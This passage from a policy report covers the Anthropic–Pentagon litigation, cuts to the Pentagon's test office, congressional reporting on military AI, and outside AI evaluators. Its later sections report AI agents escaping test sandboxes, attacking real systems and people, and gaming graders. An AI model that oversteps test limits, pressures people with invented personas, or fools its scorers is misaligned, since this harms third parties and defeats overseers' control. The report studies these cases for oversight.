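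Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

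There was still no sign of a decision on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. If both current rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider ban cannot take effect.

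### Who else took part

Outsiders could take part in the lawsuits by filing friend-of-the-court briefs, which offer judges arguments or information from people who are not parties. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 16. Fifteen supported Anthropic, and they came from:

- former national security officials, former service secretaries and retired officers, and former defense secretary Leon Panetta with the Institute for Security and Technology
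- 149 former judges, with Democracy Defenders Fund
- the American Civil Liberties Union with the Center for Democracy & Technology, and a group of free-speech organisations that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute
- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity
- two sets of technology trade associations, and a group of investors and businesses
- the Foundation for American Innovation with other researchers and organisations, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein
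- Catholic theologians, the Faith Family Technology Network and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government. The court rejected a one-page brief from an individual and a late one from an association.

The former judges argued that courts should not defer to the government just because it invokes national security (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference*). The free-speech groups made the more ambitious claim that Anthropic's choices in designing its models are themselves protected expression (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic v. Department of War*). Lin decided the case on narrower grounds.

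Lin relied on outside briefs for one point. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Lin cited a brief by 38 AI workers, who said the actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks, and another by trade associations whose members feared similar treatment. The government had not contested the point, so she would probably have reached the same conclusion without the briefs. The appeals court majority mentions none of the briefs in the summary of its reasons.

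### Making military AI policy by contract

Tillipman argues that the dispute shows what is wrong with "regulation by contract". A law on military surveillance would apply to every supplier and Congress would debate it in public, whereas a contract binds only its two parties, who can change it in private. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed because of a public backlash, not a legal review, and the public learned of the change from a social media post by the company's chief executive.

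Contract terms are also hard to enforce against the government. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to how an agency is using its product must usually keep working and claim money later. Under an other transaction agreement, it has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software, so Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon may not fully control how the military uses it. A supplier may not even be able to withdraw its product. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

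Supporters of the Pentagon reply that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty caused when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might use the same power to stop the military from defending an ally.

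This is a good argument against giving suppliers the final say, and Amodei has said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, but it is a weaker argument for letting one cabinet secretary set the rules by memo. Voters also elect Congress, which has not settled how far the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The General Services Administration dropped a similar lawful-purpose term from its civilian contract clause after asking for public comment, whereas Hegseth imposed his term without seeking comment.

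Others could reply to Tillipman that, with Congress stalled, a supplier's refusal was the only check that worked. Without it there would probably have been no public argument about the two uses, no amendment to OpenAI's terms and no court record. But Anthropic's refusal did not secure the limits it wanted, because the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including the eight it announced in May. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its Pentagon contracts and could not see what military users typed. Refusing also carried a financial risk that few suppliers could take. The company estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

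### What the lawsuits revealed and what they could not reach

The government filed its entire record of the decision on the Northern District of California's public docket. Reporters had obtained heavily redacted contracts through FOIA, but anyone could read the court record, which included the negotiators' emails, Michael's memo and the six identical letters that Hegseth sent to congressional committees. It also included internal messages from civilian agencies, among them a State Department instruction to staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

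The case also produced some of the clearest public information about how the Pentagon tests a commercial model. According to an Anthropic executive's sworn statement, which the government did not rebut, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other baselines. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

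The ruling does not include the results and contains little about the operation that worried the appeals court. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation during a conversation with a software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's reliability. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

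Both courts were reviewing how the government treated Anthropic, and there would have been no case if the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Neither court had to decide whether the law permits mass surveillance of Americans with AI, or whether any model is reliable enough to choose targets. The judges also had no reason to examine the terms that OpenAI, Google or xAI had accepted, and a member of the public who objected to those terms would struggle to show the concrete injury needed to sue.

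Disputes like this one may also become less visible. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. A supplier with doubts about a surveillance or weapons term would then have a strong reason to settle them privately.

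## Official watchdogs over military AI and proposals to strengthen them

The Anthropic rulings did not settle whether any AI model is reliable enough to help choose targets. That question is left to the Pentagon's operational test office, government auditors and the defence committees in Congress, because they can read classified test results. The test office lost about half its staff less than two months before the CDAO announced its agreements with four AI companies.

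### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. Lawmakers were worried that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The services run the tests and the office oversees them. The purpose of an operational test is to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, and not only whether it meets its technical specifications, as POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

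The director reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress. By law, the director must write an annual report and, if it is classified or restricted, also send Congress an unclassified version. These rules protect what the director can tell Congress, but they did not stop the secretary from shrinking the office.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to stop using contractors. The office had 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The order left 46 people: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. GAO instead counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. Members of both armed services committees cited that figure in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published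 by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

Hegseth said the change supported the Pentagon's "America First" strategy and would save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Pentagon told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, was involved in the internal review. By May 2026 the Pentagon had still not produced an analysis justifying the cuts. It had also missed a 60-day deadline for telling Congress how they had affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

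GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. For about two months they also had no access to the central collection of test data, because a contractor managed it. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173. GAO attributed the drop to various factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", a phrase that Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also quoted.

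The effect on AI is harder to measure. The office oversees some systems that rely heavily on AI, such as the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that halving the office signalled faster adoption of AI without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s. But the office's main legal duty is to oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds, and any others that the director or the secretary designates. A prototype chatbot agreement worth up to $200 million would probably fall below the thresholds, so even at full strength the office might not have examined the models the Pentagon bought in 2025.

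That gap may be growing. GAO raised concerns that the armed services might be using rapid prototyping and a fast-track purchasing route to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts were on the office's list, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to increase oversight of them.

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Officials had already cleared each report for release, and anyone who wanted copies could have saved them years ago. This weakens one possible argument for the removal, that many harmless reports together reveal a pattern of weaknesses.

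Congress tried to protect the office in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 by telling the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In its next budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### What auditors found, and what became of it

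GAO made 13 recommendations in its December 2025 review of weapons testing. It wanted the Pentagon to involve testers when planning a purchase, test in repeated rounds and collect users' views throughout. This advice suits AI models well because suppliers update them often, so the results of a single test before delivery soon go out of date. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' August letter, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13.

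In its June report on the test office, GAO made no formal recommendations but left three matters for Congress to consider: whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the office needs more secure workspace and a government-run store of test data.

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general audited one of the military's most expensive AI-related projects, a headset that overlays information on a soldier's view and, in later versions, uses AI to help identify objects. The Army had given Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for the headsets in 2021. The audit found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable using them in combat. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub 2026),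 reports that a congressman disclosed in 2023 that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army had spent about $1.5 billion by then. It adds that Anduril took over from Microsoft in 2025, but that by March 2026 the Army had yet to choose an effective prototype.

The same fault could occur with a chatbot. If nobody decides in advance how many errors are acceptable, officials can call almost any test result a success.

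Some of the most useful findings came from inside the Pentagon. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, reviewed how contractors had answered its questions about responsible AI. Some had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review concluded that the Pentagon lacked suitable staff or tools to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025. In September 2025, an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in the security of an AI-enabled communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army said it had "mitigated" them immediately.

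These reviews suggest that insiders often know about a problem well before the public does, and that an auditor's recommendation has little effect if the Pentagon chooses not to act on it. None of the reviews tested a language model in combat use.

### What Congress receives

Several of Congress's reporting rules concern the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which covers systems that can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had ever required the review. In 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

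Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill from the Institute for Law & AI, set out what Congress now requires:

| Defence act | What Congress receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 | A report on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, including any with waivers | Every year through 2029 |
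| 2026, section 1061 | Notice of each waiver, with the weapon, the reason and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |
| 2026, section 1513 | An update on security standards for AI systems and their suppliers | By 16 June 2026 |
| 2026, section 1533 | Briefings on a common method for assessing AI models | Within 30 days of each main milestone |
| 2026, section 1535 | A report on advanced AI, its risks and how to keep people in charge of decisions | By 31 January 2027 |

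All of this goes to congressional committees, and nothing in the table requires anyone to publish it. But the waiver notices must be unclassified, so a committee could release them without declassifying anything.

Congress could learn the most about language models from the assessments under section 1533, but they will come late. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish the assessment method and until January 2028 to apply it to its major AI systems. Developers will probably have replaced most of today's models by then. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year, and the definition excludes systems used solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful models, used for the most serious purposes, may have few users.

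By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee of senior officials due to report in January. The law does not require the Pentagon to say whether it has done so, so Congress may not know either. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing in March.

### The defence bill for 2027

The House and Senate took different approaches to military AI in their drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. The House wanted the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and include procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists a House programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and a provision for deploying AI quickly. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee had proposed versions of both.

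The Senate committee's more detailed draft required that people be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft barred AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also encouraged the military to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. Most of the language came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also included an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that was meant to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

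The Senate draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The office would do this demanding job with 30 civilian posts.

Both chambers also wanted to receive less paperwork. The House draft dropped about 40 reporting requirements, and the Senate draft repealed dozens of older provisions. Some of those reports may have been useless, but it is worth checking whether each repeal removes something Congress needs to oversee AI.

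The Senate committee reported its version of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which still needed final votes and the president's signature. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released a version that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, two of the problems GAO and the lawmakers had raised. Another section would write the Pentagon's new science and technology board into law.

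### Trying the proposals on a targeting tool

Suppose a military headquarters uses a language model to read intercepted messages and informants' reports. The model lists people who may belong to an armed group, with their likely locations. An analyst checks each name, and a commander decides whether to strike.

Language models can misread sarcasm or coded language, especially in languages other than English, and busy analysts may trust such a tool's list too readily. Toh and Ayoub cite press reports that some Israeli analysts approved an AI system's suggestions in Gaza based on one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two. The Israeli military has said that its analysts verify such tools' output.

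Most of the existing checks could easily fail to cover the tool. A person approves each strike, so the directive on autonomous weapons would probably not require a senior review, and there would be no waiver to report. If 200 people used the tool, it would not count as a major system under section 1533. The test office would have to oversee it only if it belonged to a large enough programme or someone designated it.

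A Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security would probably apply, because it treats classifying someone as a terrorist or security threat as a "high-impact" use. It requires testing and a risk assessment. But the Pentagon does not have to show Congress its list of high-impact uses, and its chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

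The Brennan Center's first recommendation to the Pentagon is to expand the test office and have it examine more AI programmes. For the targeting tool, testers could give two groups of analysts the same set of old intelligence, let only one group use the model, and compare how many people each group wrongly listed. The test office and the defence committees would see the full results, and the public would get an unclassified summary. A realistic trial might take weeks or months, and testers would have to repeat at least part of it after a major model update.

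Hegseth has in effect rejected that trade. In his January AI strategy he wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for making the West less able to deter China. Some industry leaders want the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software, though a supplier has an obvious interest in passing its own test. Toh and Ayoub reply that regulators let Boeing do something similar before two fatal crashes. Rushing out a weapon saves no time if it fails in the field, and they note that drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine proved error-prone and easy to jam.

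Statutory limits would give investigators a rule to apply after something goes wrong. If the Senate's record-keeping requirement covered targeting tools as well as weapons, an inspector general looking into a mistaken strike could trace which messages had put a name on the target list. Recording the "logic" would be harder, because the reasons a language model writes out may not be what produced its answer. The records would be highly sensitive, but they could stay classified.

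The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits mainly because a company had set them, an objection that does not apply to limits passed by Congress. A stronger objection is that a statute can go out of date as the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. The Brennan Center also wants Congress to restrict the "urgent military need" exception to real emergencies, with a time limit, and to identify and ban weapons that leave too little room for human judgment.

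The Brennan Center proposes publishing unclassified descriptions of high-impact AI systems, with links to the purchase records and an account of how officials managed the risks. If the military used a language model to list suspected militants, the public could then learn of that use, whether anyone other than the supplier had tested the model, and whether officials had waived any safeguards. A bill from Senator Peter Welch would require annual risk assessments, which the Brennan Center treats as a starting point.

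Detailed test results are more dangerous to publish than summaries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that image-recognition software from Project Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. An enemy could use the snow figure to decide when to move. A summary could be limited to whether the software met its accuracy standard and whether officials had restricted its use. In 2023 the Pentagon justified its silence about the directive by saying it could not comment on "individual weapons systems". That restriction would not prevent it from publishing the number of waivers in force.

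A civil liberties reviewer with a security clearance could examine what a summary leaves out. Toh and Ayoub criticise the Biden memorandum for not requiring agencies to tell Congress or an outside body, such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, how they are complying. A reviewer could check whether the targeting tool draws on Americans' phone locations bought from data brokers, then publish a censored report. The risk to secrecy would be small, but a review could take months, and the Pentagon could argue that its inspector general can already do this.

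The reviewer's mandate would matter a great deal. The oversight board covers counterterrorism and is mainly concerned with Americans' rights, so it might not examine the case of a foreign shopkeeper whom the model wrongly listed. The Brennan Center notes that no independent process exists for investigating how AI-generated intelligence contributes to deadly mistakes. The reviewer would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board, leaving it with too few members to function fully.

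Wider audit rights would extend scrutiny to the supplier. GAO can already examine some companies' records under other transaction agreements, but new suppliers are often exempt. The Brennan Center wants the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems and monitor their risks. An auditor of the targeting tool could then compare the supplier's test results with what the supplier had told the military, and check whether an update had changed the model's behaviour. A pending Senate bill, S. 4656, lists incidents that would apparently require notice to the Pentagon, including unauthorised autonomous action by a model that nobody had previously disclosed.

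Companies that dislike federal accounting rules would probably resist broader audits too. An audit right limited to test records and model changes would burden them less, because they could grant it without adopting a new accounting system. Developers would still want assurance that rivals could not see the results.

The Senate's draft also required public reporting of other transaction agreements on the same terms as ordinary contracts. This reporting might help reveal who makes the targeting tool, but it would not show how well the tool works. About half of these agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and the public record does not always name every member or show how the money is divided.

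Congress could close one of the widest gaps by changing the definition in section 1533 to cover every model that helps choose targets, however few people use it. The Pentagon would then have to assess this tool. The January 2028 deadline would still be too late for a model already in use, so Congress would also need to set an earlier deadline for targeting models.

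## What evaluators outside the federal programme publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same American models as the US testing centre and publishes far more of its findings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate a serious failure in its own testing and publish a report on it. Both cases involve hacking ability, the subject of the classified benchmark in the White House's review framework, so they are a good test of the claim that serious evaluation has to be secret.

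### What the British institute publishes

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press's comparison with the American centre. Like the centre, AISI relies on developers' cooperation. In 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

Because AISI is part of a government department, a parliamentary committee can question its ministers and officials, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending. Anyone can request its records under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. Like the American Act, it has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, but UK officials who rely on either must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. Information that a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection. A requester who is refused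 can complain to the Information Commissioner without going to court. None of this guarantees the release of a particular test result, and AISI mostly decides for itself how open to be about its tests.

AISI has released much of the software it uses. It published Inspect, its testing platform, in 2024, and later added tools for isolating models during tests and for reading the long transcripts that AI agents produce. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of evaluations.

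It also publishes findings on named American models. In spring 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The American centre has not published a full report on an American model since 2024.

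Some of AISI's posts describe weaknesses in its own methods. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity. In July it said it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Anyone who relies on AISI's scores needs to know about these weaknesses, and publishing them gives attackers little help.

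AISI appears more guarded about biology. Its two posts on the subject in October 2026 dealt with specialised protein models and with coding agents as a group, and neither title named a leading chatbot. Treating biology differently would be sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could be dangerous.

### A failure in the institute's own test

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had used the internet access AISI gave them to target real people and organisations. AISI published an account a week later.

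According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

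AISI also described its own mistakes. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so agents saw no solution within the rules. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It promised to correct all three. By October, open access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

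On 23 October AISI published a second account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person.

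Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The published extracts leave out the maintainer's name and the code name of the simulated network. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for an independent review.

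AISI could not have kept the incident entirely secret, because the attempted attack took place on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and both the maintainer and GitHub's staff knew about it. But within a week AISI gave the number of runs, named the models and described its errors, when it could have published only a short statement. METR's review matters because AISI was otherwise the main judge of its own conduct.

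### Guidance from ten governments

The United States has helped write international advice on testing AI. The American centre founded a network of government testing bodies in November 2024, and it now has ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Industry and technical organisations also attended the network's December 2025 meeting, which the centre hosted in San Diego. The UK became the network's coordinator afterwards, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists advocating for US interests among the centre's aims in the network.

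The network completed its first full guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) advises independent evaluators who run automated tests to define what they are measuring before they start and to check automated scoring against human judgments. If they adjust a test, they should record each change, the reason and the effect, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies or the interpretation of results, which are among the most important parts of a security review.

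The guidance builds mainly on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks. It links to the first public draft, so it may not reflect the comments NIST received from researchers and civil rights groups.

Civil society had a smaller part. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions civil society organisations and industry leaders at the network's July gathering in Seoul. But the network says it developed the guidance from its members' work, and AISI does not mention a public consultation on the text.

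The Canadian institute's companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest. Reporting uncertainty matters because a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions, so a rival that scored 87 might be no better.

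The Canadian institute would withhold dangerous material, techniques for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers training on them. It suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

The American centre could meet this standard. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro came close, and the Canadian institute cites the centre's template for reporting evaluations.

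### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got out of their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

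On 26 August OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), and a full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, released a joint investigation the same day. The next day Redwood posted a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The public had both the company's account and an outside one within six weeks of the first disclosure.

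METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms on which OpenAI agreed, on 29 July, to give outside investigators access. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the AI agents had sent one another.

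At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. They say the later visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside access produce useful results, and this case suggests that it helps to let evaluators return for what they find missing.

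Outside evaluators also changed the public account of the break-in. In July OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's August summary also describes that motive.

METR reported that the agreement limited its investigation to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended on 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

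The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The transcripts were so long that AI tools had to do much of the reading, and METR expects these tools made mistakes it did not catch. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records.

These limits left some of the most serious admissions unchecked. OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in July had not understood the significance of the messages. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But the investigators' scope did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not see its report before publication, so the public has only the company's word for what its managers knew.

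OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed the public version to include 30 direct excerpts of the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment in drafting and redacting the report. It stood by its findings and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

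A commenter on a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the federal board that investigates plane crashes. METR had proposed a broader inquiry into causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August report was of the narrower kind and is not a verdict on OpenAI's safety.

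### The developers' consent

Neither AISI nor METR can compel a developer to cooperate. AISI needs companies to switch off the filters that block hacking and let it read a model's full reasoning, and METR needed an invitation. A company that disliked a report could refuse access next time, and METR's admission shows that evaluators think about this as they write. The public record may also be skewed, because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies did not invite anyone to investigate.

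AISI and the American centre both depend on voluntary agreements with developers, which is a strong reason not to call either fully independent. But this dependence does not explain the American centre's silence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft work with both governments, and AISI has still published unflattering results about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The American agreements, which remain unpublished, may give developers more control over publication.

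### What a federal programme could copy

| Practice | Who did it | What a federal programme would need |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results on a named American model | AISI, on GPT-5.5 and others | The developer's agreement for confidential results, and permission from the White House |
| Releasing test software while keeping some tasks private | AISI | Staff time, and a check for sensitive code |
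| Disclosing who invited the evaluator, the scope, any payment and the right to redact | METR | Very little, since these terms reveal no test questions |
| Stating whether redactions affect the conclusions | METR | A reviewer who has read the full version |
| Giving a few outsiders complete transcripts and others an edited set | AISI and Anthropic | Security clearances, if the tests are classified |
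| Reporting a failure in its own tests | AISI and OpenAI | Protection for officials who publish bad news |

The practices in the middle of the table would be the easiest to adopt. The Pentagon could tell readers whether an outside team had examined a model on a classified network, who chose the team, and what it was not allowed to study, without publishing anything else.

Other practices depend on conditions that the federal programme lacks. AISI has a much larger budget than the American centre, and it kept publishing on American models after the centre's pause in June. But AISI also sits inside a government department, so ministers could presumably restrict its publishing.

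Both incidents also involved people outside the organisation running the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and a software maintainer had publicly challenged Mythos 5's code. If a model misbehaved on a classified military network, there might be no outsider to notice. The Pentagon would then face much less pressure to disclose the incident, and an inspector general or a congressional committee might hear of it only if someone inside reported it.

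The American centre could follow its own October 2026 guidance for companies and disclose serious unauthorised actions by AI agents in its unclassified tests.

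## Proposals for independent evaluation of AI models

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute need a developer's consent to investigate its models properly. In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress, policy researchers and developers proposed ways to make outside testing routine, and some wanted to make it compulsory.

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask four questions about each proposal:

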